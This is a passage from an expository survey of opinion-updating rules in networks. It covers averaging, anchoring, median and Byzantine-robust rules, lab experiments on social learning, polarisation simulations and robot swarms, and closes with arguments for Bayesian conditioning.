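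The Bayesians' advantage depends on how well they know one another. In the example with weights of 60% and 40%, suppose the second group actually puts 50% on its own signals, not 40%. The subtraction then leaves 20% of the weight on outdated information, which is still better than either group's average. If the true weights were 51% and 49%, the agent would have to take 25.5 times one average and subtract 24.5 times the other. An error of one percentage point about the second group's weight would leave about a quarter of the weight on outdated information.

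## How do simple rules cope with noisy, biased or lying neighbours?

Agents who average beliefs need no model of how their neighbours form those beliefs, but they do need to hear them correctly. *Consensus and Disagreement*, by Abhijit Banerjee and Olivier Compte, shows that when agents slightly mishear or misread one another, plain averaging can do much worse than ignoring everyone else.

### How a small error grows

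Suppose Lena and Max each estimate a number, and in every round each moves to the average of their own estimate and the other's. Both start at the correct value, 100. Max hears Lena accurately, but Lena always takes Max's estimate to be one unit higher than it is, perhaps because she wrongly thinks he is too cautious and corrects for it.

In the first round, Lena averages 100 and 101 and moves to 100.5, while Max stays at 100. In the second, Lena moves to 100.75 and Max to 100.25. From then on, both estimates rise by 0.25 every round. Lena keeps raising her estimate because she wrongly thinks Max's is higher, and Max keeps raising his toward hers. After 400 rounds, both estimates are around 200.

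If Lena's error is ξ₁ and Max's is ξ₂, the average of their estimates changes by (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/4 per round, so it stays constant only if the errors cancel. Banerjee and Compte generalise this to connected networks where everyone uses DeGroot's rule. They prove that for almost every combination of persistent errors, including cases where only one agent makes an error, all the estimates move without limit in the same direction, whatever the agents' first opinions were.

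Errors that vary from round to round and average out to zero do less harm, but they also accumulate. If each agent's error has a standard deviation of one unit, the average of the two estimates is typically about 3.5 units off after 100 rounds, compared with 25 units for Lena's constant error.

### Holding on to a first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule in 1990 that prevents this runaway growth. Each agent keeps returning to its first opinion x_i:

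y_i(t+1) = (1 − γ_i) × y_i(t) + γ_i × [m_i × x_i + (1 − m_i) × (what i hears)].

Here y_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, γ_i is how far it moves each round, and m_i is the weight it keeps on its first opinion. DeGroot's rule is the case where m_i is zero. A Bayesian would not give its first signal weight again each round, because its current belief already includes that signal.

If Lena and Max both keep a weight of 20% on their first opinions, Lena settles at about 102.2 and Max at about 101.8. In the long run, a persistent error ξ has the same effect as shifting the agent's first opinion by ξ(1 − m)/m, where m is the weight on that opinion. For Lena, this shift is four units at a weight of 20% but 99 units at a weight of 1%.

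Anchoring makes each agent give its own signal too much weight and learn less from the other's. The table shows the combined effect when the errors in the agents' first opinions are independent with variance 1. Each agent also has an independent, persistent hearing error with variance 0.001, so the hearing error is typically about 3% as large as the error in a first opinion.

| Weight both agents keep on their first opinion | Variance of each agent's final error |
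|---|---|
| 0% (DeGroot) | Grows without limit |
| 1% | 5.4 |
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 12% | 0.53 |
| 21% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 100% (ignoring the other agent) | 1 |

If the agents heard each other perfectly, the lowest possible variance would be 0.5, only slightly below the variance at a weight of 21%. At a weight of 1%, they would do better to ignore each other.

If each agent chooses the weight m on its own opinion that makes its estimate most accurate, given the other's choice, both choose about 12%. The accumulated error in what an agent hears has a variance of roughly 2v/m², where v is the variance of the hearing errors. An agent keeps more weight on its own opinion when the other's reports are less reliable, and the two agents' choices balance when m is about 2v/m², which makes m about the cube root of 2v. Banerjee and Compte prove that weights scale with the cube root of v in any fixed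 network when the errors are small. Reducing the variance of the errors by a factor of a thousand therefore reduces the weight only by a factor of ten, so even tiny errors justify some anchoring.

The best weight for the pair is about 21%, because each agent's anchoring also helps the other. When Lena keeps more weight on her first opinion, fewer of Max's errors return to him. Her reports also reflect more of her own signal and less of what he already knows. Banerjee and Compte prove that when each agent chooses the weight that is best for itself, the group would always gain if any one agent anchored slightly more.

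If communication is perfect, agents who choose their own updating rules will all use DeGroot's rule. By adjusting how far they move their opinions each round, they also end up weighting every signal correctly. Anchoring to their initial opinions helps only when communication is faulty.

The timing of communication can also go wrong. Suppose Lena and Max use DeGroot's rule and move halfway towards each other, but Max updates only every third round. His influence rises from 50% to 87.5%, because Lena has moved most of the way to him before he listens to her. With the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, the schedule doesn't affect where opinions settle.

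Lena and Max could do even better if Lena combined Max's first report with her own opinion once and then stopped listening, while Max kept averaging. Errors would then not pass back and forth between them. But each would have to know their role, and Lena would have to know whether Max's first report already included her own opinion, which she can't be sure of if messages sometimes get lost.

Banerjee and Compte also consider two large, separate groups, each with a central agent who only passes on the average of the others' opinions. When members keep little weight on their first opinions, halving that weight roughly halves the typical distance between two members of the same group and doubles the typical distance between the two groups' averages. Members who agree closely may therefore have accumulated more error rather than more knowledge.

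### The same problem in Bayesian groups

Banerjee and Compte compare these echoes with the fragile Bayesian learning that Frick and colleagues discovered. In their version, everyone overestimates how favourable tastes are by a small amount ξ, so people keep seeing more refusals than they expect and lowering their opinion of the product.

DeGroot agents and these Bayesians fail for a similar reason. Both groups are drawn towards agreement, but the error means that no shared opinion matches what everyone sees or hears, so their opinions keep moving until they reach the edge of the possible range. (In the earlier example with cutoffs, beliefs stopped at 0.3 because the error happened to be zero there.)

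Suppose that a share q of people act only on their private signals. If their choices respond to quality about as strongly as everyone else's, the others' beliefs stop roughly ξ(1 − q)/q from the truth, the same formula as for the agents who anchor, with q in place of m. With ξ = 0.01, the others' beliefs are off by 0.09 if a tenth of the people are independent and by about 1 if a hundredth are.

Bohren and Hauser's independent agents gave complete protection against small enough errors because there were only two states, so beliefs could not shift from the truth to a state close to it. With a continuous range of states, independent agents only limit the damage from errors.

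Independent agents do badly themselves because they ignore useful information. The share of independent agents that minimises the group's total loss again scales with the cube root of the error's variance. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, every agent can instead be partly independent.

All this assumes a fixed state. If the state changes, an agent's first opinion becomes outdated, and Banerjee and Compte suggest that agents would have to renew it periodically from their latest private signals.

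### How one agent can move everyone

Anchoring can be harmful when only one agent does it. Suppose Max and Lena hear each other perfectly and Max uses DeGroot's rule, but Lena keeps a weight of 1% on her first opinion. Their opinions can settle only when Max agrees with Lena and Lena's opinion equals 1% of her first opinion plus 99% of Max's current one. Both conditions hold only when both agents hold Lena's first opinion, so Max's evidence has no influence on the final opinions.

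The same happens in a connected network of any size if everyone else uses DeGroot's rule. Banerjee and Compte credit Manuel Mueller-Frank with a similar observation in 2017. He concluded from it that the outcome of learning is highly sensitive to small departures from DeGroot's rule. An agent that wanted to mislead a group could pick a false opinion and give it a very small weight in every round. Its neighbours might not notice, since it would still seem to listen to them.

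But this manipulation is slow. If Lena and Max each move halfway in every round, their distance from her first opinion halves about every 280 rounds. In a group of a thousand agents with equal influence who mix their opinions quickly, halving that distance would take about 140,000 rounds, so a group that stops talking after a few hundred rounds is fairly safe.

The other agents can also protect themselves by anchoring, which means keeping some weight on their first opinions. Max has about 9% of the influence if he keeps a weight of 0.1% on his first opinion, and about 95% if he keeps 20%.

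### Medians and other robust rules

When an agent averages its neighbours' reports, one extreme report can move its estimate as far as the sender likes. Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2019), in *Robust Opinion Aggregation and its Dynamics*, study a broader class of rules based on the statistician Peter Huber's theory of robust estimation. The average minimises the total squared distance from the reports. If an agent minimises the total absolute distance instead, it gets the median, which one extreme report can barely move.

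They call a rule for combining opinions robust if it has three properties:

- Agents who all agree do not change their opinions.
- If some opinions rise and none fall, no agent's new opinion falls.
- If every opinion shifts by the same amount, so do all the new opinions.

The median satisfies these conditions, but so do the average and the rule of always adopting the highest opinion. A rule can therefore be robust in this sense and still give a liar complete control.

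Taking the median protects against some liars. Suppose four honest agents with opinions of 48, 49, 51 and 52 and an automated account that always reports 90 all hear one another. If the honest agents take the median of all five opinions, they move to 51 and stay there. If they take the average, they move to 58, then to about 64, and keep getting closer to 90.

The median also stops some of the echoes when only a minority has the error, but it can do worse than averaging when everyone shares the error. Suppose Lena, Max and Nora all hear one another, start at 100 and use the median. If only Lena hears the others one unit too high, she moves to 101 and nobody moves again. If all three hear one another one unit too high, their opinions rise by one unit per round, compared with two thirds of a unit if they average.

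When all reports are sound, the median wastes information. With normally distributed errors, the median of a large number of reports has a variance about 57% higher than the average's, which is like throwing away 36% of the reports. (If very large errors are common, the median can be more accurate than the average even though nobody lies.)

Skewed errors are a more serious problem. If nine people in ten guess one unit too low and the tenth guesses nine units too high, the errors average zero, so the average of a large crowd is right, but the median stays one unit too low however large the crowd gets. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' proof that crowds become wise therefore assumes that errors are symmetric, as well as Golub and Jackson's condition that each agent's influence shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. They also prove that any rule that makes a crowd wise in Golub and Jackson's sense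 has another robust rule arbitrarily close to it that does not make the crowd wise.

The published version of the paper, *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation* (2024), adds that agents may ignore some of their neighbours under these rules, so a finite group can disagree forever. Suppose five agents hold an opinion of 40 and another five hold 60. Members of each group all hear one another, and one member of each also hears one member of the other group. If agents adopt the median of the opinions they hear, nobody ever moves, because even an agent who hears the other group hears five matching opinions, including its own, and only one different one. If they adopted the average instead, they would all end up at 50.

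*Granular DeGroot Dynamics* studies a version of DeGroot's rule in which agents round their opinions to a coarse scale. An agent that averages its own opinion of 50%, nine neighbours' opinions of 50% and an automated account's 90% gets 53.6%. If the scale has steps of ten points, the agent rounds this to 50%, so the account has no effect. The paper proves that on networks that don't branch too fast, each agent's opinion eventually settles or alternates between two values, even if some accounts never change their opinions. But rounding can also erase small corrections from honest neighbours.

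### Learning among liars

Engineers often prepare for Byzantine agents, which are worse than stubborn accounts because they may send any message, including different lies to different neighbours. Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, also assume that these agents know everything about the network and can work together. Honest agents know only that there are at most f liars, not who they are.

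A single liar can mislead honest agents who use the log-linear rule, even if they keep receiving good evidence. Suppose five agents all hear one another and weight all beliefs equally. Four are honest and receive a new signal each round that is correct 70% of the time. The fifth always reports a probability of 1% for the true hypothesis. Each round, the new signal adds 0.34 to an honest agent's log-odds on average, while the liar's report moves them a fifth of the way towards the liar's own log-odds. These effects balance when the honest agents give the true hypothesis a probability of about 5%, so they remain nearly certain of a false one.

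To prevent this, Su and Vaidya have agents compare two hypotheses at a time. For each pair, an honest agent takes three steps in every round:

1. It sorts the log-odds its neighbours report and discards the f highest and the f lowest.
2. It averages the remaining reports with its own last log-odds.
3. It adds the weight of all the private evidence it has received so far.

If a lie survives the first step, the agent has discarded f reports at least as high and f at least as low. At most f − 1 of the discarded reports on either side can be lies, so at least one on each side is honest. The surviving lie is therefore within the range of honest neighbours' beliefs.

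The third step makes beliefs far too confident. The agent adds its entire record of evidence every round, so after ten rounds it has counted its first signal ten times. A lone agent with ten 70% signals would on average have log-odds of about 18.6 (a hundred million to one) instead of 3.4 (30 to one). Su and Vaidya point out that without liars, the log-odds against false hypotheses grow with the square of time, while the evidence grows only in proportion to time. The method can identify the right hypothesis, but the agents' stated probabilities don't measure how likely they are to be right.

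It also needs spare links and spare evidence. If we remove the liars and then up to f more incoming links from each honest agent, exactly one group must remain whose members can all reach one another and hear nobody outside the group, whichever links we choose. For every false hypothesis, someone in this group must have evidence that distinguishes that hypothesis from the truth. Su and Vaidya show that no method based on reaching consensus can work under weaker conditions.

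Three agents who all hear one another cannot cope with one liar, because each honest agent receives two reports and has to discard both. Four agents can, if at least three of them have evidence on each pair of hypotheses. In an earlier version of the method, agents compared all the hypotheses together instead of in pairs. With ten hypotheses and one liar, that version needed a network that could tolerate losing ten links per honest agent instead of one, and the calculation was prohibitively slow.

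### Protecting the min-rule

Under the min-rule, an agent adopts the lowest belief it finds in each hypothesis, then rescales so that its beliefs sum to 100%. A liar can therefore do lasting damage with a single message. Suppose the hypotheses are A and B, A is true, and Max is 99% sure of it. If a neighbour reports 0% for A, Max must then report 0% for A and 100% for B. His own last report keeps the minimum for A at zero in later rounds, even if the liar never speaks again, and everyone who hears Max also drops A to 0%.

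A milder lie has only a temporary effect. If the liar keeps reporting 0.1% for A, Max at first gives A a probability of only 9%, because 0.1% is a tenth of his private belief in B. As his private evidence accumulates, his belief in B falls far below 0.1%, and after rescaling he is nearly sure of A again. To keep him wrong without reporting zero, the liar would have to report ever smaller numbers. A constant lie has a lasting effect on a log-linear agent.

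Mitra and colleagues protect the min-rule by having agents discard extreme reports. For each hypothesis, an agent ignores the f highest and f lowest beliefs among its neighbours, then takes the minimum of the rest and its own private belief. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours relies on its private evidence alone. Suppose three honest neighbours tell Max they are 90%, 95% and 97% sure of A, and a liar reports 0%. With f = 1, Max discards the 0% and the 97%, so the minimum for A is 90%. The minimum for B is his own private belief of 1%, so after rescaling he is about 99% sure of A.

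In this model, each honest agent has at most f lying neighbours, so a large network may contain many more than f liars. The requirement is that in any set of agents who cannot tell two hypotheses apart on their own, at least one hears 2f + 1 or more agents outside the set. So unless every agent can tell the two hypotheses apart, at least 2f + 1 agents must be able to, or three when f = 1. An engineer can check the requirement quickly, even for a large network.

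In Mitra and colleagues' simulation, nine agents chose among three hypotheses, and one agent lied by giving the true hypothesis a probability of only 10%. An honest agent learned the truth when it used the protected rule, but not when it used DeGroot-type or log-linear averaging.

Protecting against liars lowers the guaranteed speed of learning. Without liars, agents reject a false hypothesis at least as fast as the best-informed agent could alone. With the protected rule, the theorems guarantee only the speed of the worst-informed honest agent who can reject it. If the informed agents' divergences range from 0.1 to 0.5, reaching odds of a thousand to one could take about 69 rounds instead of 14.

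The protected rule also fails when only one agent has useful evidence, although the ordinary min-rule works best in that case. If an expert gives B a probability of 1% and everyone else gives it 50%, the expert's neighbours discard the 1% because they cannot tell an honest agent with unusual evidence from a liar. The group therefore needs several experts on every question.

### Liars and wrong models together

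These defences, like the ordinary min-rule, assume that one hypothesis fits every honest agent's evidence. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Su and Vaidya note that their method can find the hypothesis that best fits the group's evidence, but only in the version without liars.

The two kinds of protection are hard to combine. In Su and Vaidya's method, a liar can influence which honest reports an agent discards, and so how much weight each honest agent gets. This does little harm if one hypothesis is true, because no honest agent's evidence favours a false hypothesis in the long run. If every hypothesis is wrong, honest agents' evidence may favour different hypotheses, and the group's conclusion then depends on these weights.

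In the earlier example with hypotheses X, Y and Z, two agents with equal influence settled on Z, but they would have settled on X if the first had 80% of the influence. In a larger group with the same division of evidence, liars could move the group from Z to X by shifting influence towards agents with the same kind of evidence as the first, even if agents discarded every extreme report.

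## What do experiments and simulations show?

Most of the results so far are theorems about agents who follow a rule exactly. To find out which rule people follow, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017 (*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*).

The participants played in groups of seven. They sat apart, and each saw a map of the group's network with their own position marked. The staff randomly picked one of two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with two yellow and five blue. Each player received one private signal about which bag it was, and the signal had a 5/7 probability of being right. In every round, the players saw all their neighbours' earlier guesses and then guessed the bag. A game lasted six rounds on average,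 and a correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned a villager most of a day's wage.

Players heard their neighbours' guesses but not their beliefs, so the researchers adapted DeGroot's rule. Their DeGroot learner adopts the most common guess from the last round, counting its own, and keeps its own guess in a tie. Their Bayesian learner works out what the guesses reveal about the signals, knowing that some of the others are DeGroot learners. Both kinds follow the majority the first time they see their neighbours' guesses, so the researchers could distinguish them only in later rounds.

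The researchers estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are 13 and 18 percentage points respectively, so the villagers' share could be zero and the students' could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The raw behaviour is consistent with these estimates. The table shows how often players did things that members of a fully Bayesian group would never do.

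| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster stays on a wrong guess that Bayesians would have corrected | 95% | 30% |
| A player doesn't copy a neighbour who hears everyone the player hears | 83% | 55% |
| A player who could infer what most signals said abandons that answer when a DeGroot learner would | 95% | 60% |

Results from other laboratories are mixed too. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that Choi, Gale and Kariv found behaviour consistent with Bayes' rule in networks of three people, while Corazzini and colleagues found double counting in networks of four. Mengel and Grimm also compared the two kinds of learning, but they didn't show their subjects the network, which makes the Bayesian calculation harder.

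### How clusters get stuck

Chandrasekhar and colleagues trace the worst mistakes to what they call clans, groups of two or more people who each have at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Suppose three friends all know one another, and each also knows two outsiders. If all three guess the wrong bag, each counts at least three wrong guesses out of five, including their own. Under the majority rule, none of them will ever change their mind, whatever the outsiders say.

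The chance that all three friends are DeGroot learners with misleading signals is about 1.7% with the villagers' estimated share of DeGroot learners and 0.3% with the students' share. More clans get stuck after starting out divided. So if small clans make up a steady share of a growing network, some people will stay wrong forever, however much evidence the network holds.

The researchers also simulated the majority rule on real networks from 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20% to 25% of the network got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village over 45% did. That average is still lower than the 40% who would be wrong if nobody talked.

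Clans can do this damage when agents follow a simple rule and exchange coarse messages, which may be yes-or-no guesses or, if the clans are tight enough, beliefs rounded to a fixed number of steps. The earlier theorems of Golub and Jackson and of Mossel, Sly and Tamuz imply that, in large networks where nobody has too many neighbours, both agents who average their exact beliefs and Bayesians who hear only guesses find the truth. The experiment is therefore evidence against majority voting in tight clusters, but not against averaging exact beliefs.

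The experiment also provides more evidence about precision than about robustness, because the players knew the network and the quality of the signals. The main source of error they faced was one another's mistakes. When both theories called for following the majority, players did something else about 13% of the time. The Bayesian learners in the model assume that nobody makes such mistakes. By the fourth round, 58% of sessions had at least one player who had seen guesses that were impossible under that assumption, a case in which Bayes' rule gives no answer.

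A Bayesian could allow for slips, but the calculation would take impractically long. If the calculation for seven fully Bayesian players over six rounds took one second without slips, the researchers' method would take about 377 million years when allowing for slips. Someone who follows the majority avoids this problem because they don't try to explain their neighbours' guesses.

### Rewarding the best explanation

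Simulations can show whether a group would do better with a different rule. *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (Douven and Wenmackers 2017) compares Bayes' rule with a rule that gives extra probability to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* (Pettigrew 2021) describes how the simulations worked.

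Under the bonus rule, an agent applies Bayes' rule but, before rescaling, adds a fixed bonus c to the hypothesis that makes the evidence most probable. Suppose an urn is equally likely to hold two violet balls and one green or two green and one violet. After drawing a violet ball, a Bayesian is 67% sure that the urn is mostly violet. An agent with a bonus of 0.1 is 72% sure, and one with a bonus of 1 is 89% sure.

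In the simulations, every agent had its own urn of ten balls, and all the urns had the same unknown number of violet balls. In each cycle, every agent drew some balls, updated its beliefs, and then averaged them with those of all agents whose beliefs were close enough to its own. Douven and Wenmackers tried eleven bonuses from 0 (Bayes' rule) to 1 and eleven limits on how much beliefs could differ and still be averaged.

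The bonus rule was usually more accurate. Unless the urns held one or nine violet balls, some combination of bonus and limit gave a lower average error than Bayes' rule with any limit. This comparison favors the bonus rule because it uses the best bonus for each urn, which agents who don't know the urn's contents couldn't choose. But Douven and Wenmackers also found a single setting that did better than Bayes' rule for every urn with two to eight violet balls. They conclude that the bonus rule outperforms Bayes' rule in a social setting by every desirable criterion.

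For agents who learn alone, which rule does better depends on how accuracy is measured. Douven compared Bayes' rule with the bonus rule after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws, and the bonus rule was more likely to be the more accurate one at each point. However, it was usually only slightly more accurate when it did better and much less accurate when it did worse, so Bayes' rule had the lower expected error.

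Averaging probably explains why groups are different. As with the rules discussed earlier, agents who average their beliefs end up less confident than their combined evidence warrants, and a bonus raises their confidence again. The three-ball example shows this for three agents who each draw one ball from identical urns and then average their beliefs that the urns are mostly violet.

| What the three agents draw | Correct belief given all three draws | Bayes' rule, then averaging | Bonus of 1, then averaging |
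|---|---|---|---|
| Three violet | 89% | 67% | 89% |
| Two violet, one green | 67% | 56% | 63% |

A bonus that makes a lone agent badly overconfident brings this group close to the right answer. Neither group is fully Bayesian, though, since the agents Douven and Wenmackers call Bayesian apply Bayes' rule only to their own draws. The simulations suggest that a bonus can restore some of the precision lost through averaging. They don't show that a group using the bonus would beat one that pooled its evidence correctly, and they don't test robustness to a wrong model, because all the urns really were alike and no agent lied.

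### Bayesians who learn whom to trust

A Bayesian who isn't sure how reliable a source is can learn about the source and the state at the same time. Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson built a simulation program called Laputa, in which agents do this while they discuss a yes-or-no question. Each agent has a belief P that a claim is true and a level of trust T in each source, which is the probability it gives to the source being right. When the source asserts the claim, the agent moves to

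new belief = T × P / [T × P + (1 − T) × (1 − P)].

The message raises the agent's belief if T is above one half and lowers it if T is below one half. The agent also trusts the source more if it expected the message and less if it didn't.

*Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, 2018) reports Laputa simulations of 285 kinds of 50-agent groups, with different starting beliefs and levels of trust. All the groups polarised to some degree, and most polarised to the maximum, with agents certain of opposite answers.

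To find the cause, the researchers stopped agents from updating their trust, but the groups still polarised, only more slowly. When they stopped agents from repeating a message without new evidence, the groups still polarised completely within 30 steps. The researchers concluded that the agents, unlike rational people, cannot treat disagreement as a sign that their own judgment may be faulty.

Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, rejects this explanation. The proposed remedy is that agents should trust their own investigations less when others disagree with them, but groups also polarise when nobody investigates. Olsson argues that they polarise because the agents are assumed to allow that a source may be systematically wrong, and so take a message from a source they distrust as evidence for the opposite.

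In one of Olsson's examples, Mary gives a claim a probability of 75% and John gives it 25%. Both hear the claim from the same source, which Mary trusts at 54% and John at 46%. By the formula above, Mary moves to 78% and John to 22%. If the source keeps repeating the claim, Mary eventually becomes almost certain that it is true, and John that it is false.

Distrust can divide Bayesians who hear the same thing, as Olsson rightly says, but the simulated agents polarise more easily than Bayes' rule allows. In another of his examples, Mary and John both start with a trust of exactly 50%, and each thinks the source is as likely to be misleading as reliable. The first message does not change their beliefs, but it raises Mary's trust to 51% and lowers John's to 49%. From the second message on, their beliefs move apart.

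A Bayesian who tracked belief and trust together would not move at all. A truthful source would keep asserting a true claim, and an equally misleading source would keep asserting a false one, so the repetition favours neither possibility. Mary should stay at 75% forever. In Laputa she updates belief and trust separately, so she uses her belief to justify more trust in the source and then uses that trust to justify more belief. She has counted her first opinion twice. (If their trust starts at 54% and 46%, correct Bayesians would drift apart as well, to about 99% and 1%.)

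von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call such agents naive Bayesians and tested whether updating trust helps them. They simulated networks of 50 agents for 50 steps, with outside evidence that was right 66% of the time, and ran each simulation 100 times. Agents who updated their trust got closer to the truth at first, but agents who kept their trust fixed at 66% overtook them. Some of the groups that updated trust had split into lasting camps. With fixed trust, agents who talked to one another usually moved closer together, which fits Olsson's diagnosis, because nobody's trust was below one half.

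Updating trust did not protect the agents against bad sources here. When the outside evidence was right only 33% of the time, they moved towards the false answer in the same way as they had moved towards the true one at 66%. They started out trusting their sources and believed them, so they took further bad evidence as a reason to trust them more. These groups lost precision in the long run without becoming more robust.

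### Weighting opinions by certainty

Agents can also report how certain they are. In *Leveraging Uncertainty in Collective Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneity*, Mengers, Raoufi and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 agents who estimate a number and weight each estimate by the inverse of its stated variance. An agent whose error has a standard deviation of 2.5 gets nine times the weight of one whose error has a standard deviation of 7.5.

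The researchers tested two versions of this rule. In one, agents treat all the estimates as independent. In the other, they use covariance intersection, the cautious method from sensor engineering. They compared both versions with DeGroot averaging after ten rounds, running each setting 100 times. When agents were equally well informed and had similar numbers of neighbours, the rules performed about equally well, though assuming independence made the group's average more biased. When agents differed, weighting by certainty gave smaller errors than DeGroot averaging, and assuming independence gave the smallest.

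This is surprising, because the estimates stop being independent after one round. If the agents stood in a ring and started equally certain, those who assumed independence would triple their stated precision (inverse variance) every round. After five rounds, each would claim 243 times the information in one initial estimate, although the whole group has only 100 such estimates. The researchers measured how far the estimates were from the truth, not whether the stated variances were accurate, so this overconfidence didn't count against the rule.

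Falsely assuming independence can improve the estimates in a star network. Suppose the 100 agents are equally well informed. Equal weights give the hub about a third of the influence, as in the earlier star, and covariance intersection does the same because all the stated variances stay equal. If agents instead assume independence, the hub states a variance 50 times smaller than a leaf's after one round, because it has pooled everyone's estimates. The leaves then give the pooled estimate 98% of the weight instead of half, which mostly replaces the copies of the hub's first opinion that they picked up in the first round. In the long run, the hub has only about 9% of the influence, and the variance of the final estimate is 1.7 times the best possible value, compared with 12 times under the other two methods.

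Mengers and colleagues then made agents misjudge their own certainty. This did little harm unless agents were overconfident, and it did the most harm when the overconfident agents were the hubs of a centralised network, because they could pull everyone towards their own estimates. Covariance intersection suffered more from these errors than the version that assumes independence. Its guarantee holds only if agents don't understate their own variance, so it protects against hidden overlap between estimates but not against overconfidence. The version that assumes independence was both more precise and more robust in these tests, as long as nobody relied on the certainty it reported.

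### Robots that won't change their minds

Designers of robot swarms often use even simpler rules, since a small robot may be able to store only one opinion. *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them. Under the voter rule, a robot considers the opinion of one random neighbour. Under the majority rule, it reads eight opinions and considers the one that more than half of them share. The robots choose between two options, and the better an option is, the more often they advertise it. Stubborn robots always advertise the same option, as often as they can.

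The results come from solving equations for a very large swarm, not from physical robots. Any robot in the swarm can hear any other, and the swarm counts as having decided once 70% of the ordinary robots agree.

The majority rule generally held up better against stubborn robots, but each robot had to read eight times as many messages per step. To see how it works, suppose that option B is half as good as A, that the ordinary robots start out almost evenly divided, and that they directly adopt the opinion they have selected. The equations then give these results:

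| Stubborn robots for B, per ten ordinary robots | Ordinary robots choosing A, voter rule | Ordinary robots choosing A, majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | over 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% |

The majority rule amplifies whichever side is ahead. When two in every ten robots are stubborn, it turns a slight lead for A into near unanimity, while under the voter rule the swarm never decides. When three in every ten are stubborn, the majority rule leads the whole swarm to adopt the stubborn robots' opinion.

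How robust the majority rule looks therefore depends on the penalty for indecision. Antonic and colleagues give indecision a loss of 1 and a wrong choice a loss equal to the difference in quality, here 0.5. On that scale, the majority rule does better in both rows. A designer who considers a wrong choice worse than no choice would prefer the voter rule in the second row.

Antonic and colleagues found that when robots switched opinions directly, 15% to 20% of them could use the voter rule, which takes less work than the majority rule, without increasing the swarm's average loss. When robots instead passed through an undecided state before switching, swarms that used only the majority rule had the lowest loss.

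The study includes no Bayesian robots, so it can only rank the simple rules against each other. Its swarms also mix freely, and because any robot can hear any other, the majority rule can't leave a cluster stuck on a wrong answer. The same kind of rule did so among the Indian villagers, because members of a cluster mostly heard one another.

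## Can it be rational to depart from Bayes' rule?

Researchers who run experiments and simulations judge updating rules by their results, while philosophers have mostly asked whether an agent that departs from Bayes' rule is irrational, however well it does. Two arguments conclude that it is. The first is that such an agent will accept bets that are certain to lose money. The second is that it should expect its own beliefs to be less accurate than they could be.

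### A certain loss

The betting argument comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who presented it in a seminar at Princeton in the 1970s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. It is diachronic if the agent makes some of the bets before learning something and the rest afterwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example. An agent thinks that T has a 20% chance of being true and that S has a 50% chance if T is true. The agent will soon learn whether T is true. If it is, Bayes' rule requires a belief of 50% in S, but the agent plans to move to 60%. A bookie who knows this offers three bets:

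1. The bookie sells the agent a bet that pays 10 cents if T is true, for 2 cents.
2. The bookie buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if S is true. If T turns out false, they call this bet off.
3. If T turns out true, the bookie sells the agent a $1 bet on S for 60 cents.

The agent considers each price fair at the time. If T is true, the payouts of the two bets on S cancel, but the agent bought at 60 cents and sold at 50, so it loses 10 cents on them and gains 8 on the first bet. If T is false, it loses the 2 cents it paid for the first bet. The agent loses 2 cents either way, and the bookie can increase the loss by raising the stakes.

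An agent that plans to condition is immune to such schemes, but only if the different things it might learn exclude one another, as Gallow stresses in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. Messages from other people often don't. Suppose Max thinks A, B and C are equally likely. Lena knows which is true and will name one false hypothesis, but never A. If A is true, she picks B or C at random. "B is false" and "C is false" can both be true. If Max conditions only on the content of her message, his belief in A will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever one she names. A bookie could buy a bet from him that pays $6 if A is true for $2 before the message, and sell it back to him for $3 afterward.

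Max avoids the loss by conditioning on the fact that Lena sent this message, which leaves his belief in A at 1/3. The betting argument therefore supports conditioning on how a message came about as well as on its content. In a network, the calculations needed to account for how a message came about can take impossibly long.

### Expected accuracy

Many Bayesians came to feel that a Dutch book exposes a practical fault, and they wanted an argument about the beliefs themselves. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected accuracy, under certain conditions on how it is measured.

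The Brier penalty, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability an agent gives a hypothesis and the truth (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). Suppose an agent starts by giving hypothesis A a 50% chance and thinks its signal is right 70% of the time. The table shows the average penalty for several beliefs the agent might adopt when the signal points to A.

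| New belief in A | Penalty the agent expects | Actual average penalty if the signal is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 70% (Bayes' rule) | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The proof works for any accuracy measure on which agents always expect their own probabilities to be the most accurate. The agent's original beliefs weight the possibilities compatible with the signal in the same proportions as the Bayesian posterior does. An agent who holds the posterior expects it to be the most accurate, so the original beliefs must also give it the highest expected accuracy across those possibilities.

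The last column shows that an agent that is wrong about the signal would do better to ignore it. The theorem leaves this out, and the agent cannot know it from its own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* makes the restriction explicit: conditioning is best "by the lights of the agent's original credence function". This is consistent with the finding that conservative updating can forecast better when every candidate model is wrong. An agent that considers only coins with a 0.3 or 0.6 chance of heads will expect Bayes' rule to forecast best. If the coin is fair, the agent is mistaken, because it gave that possibility no probability.

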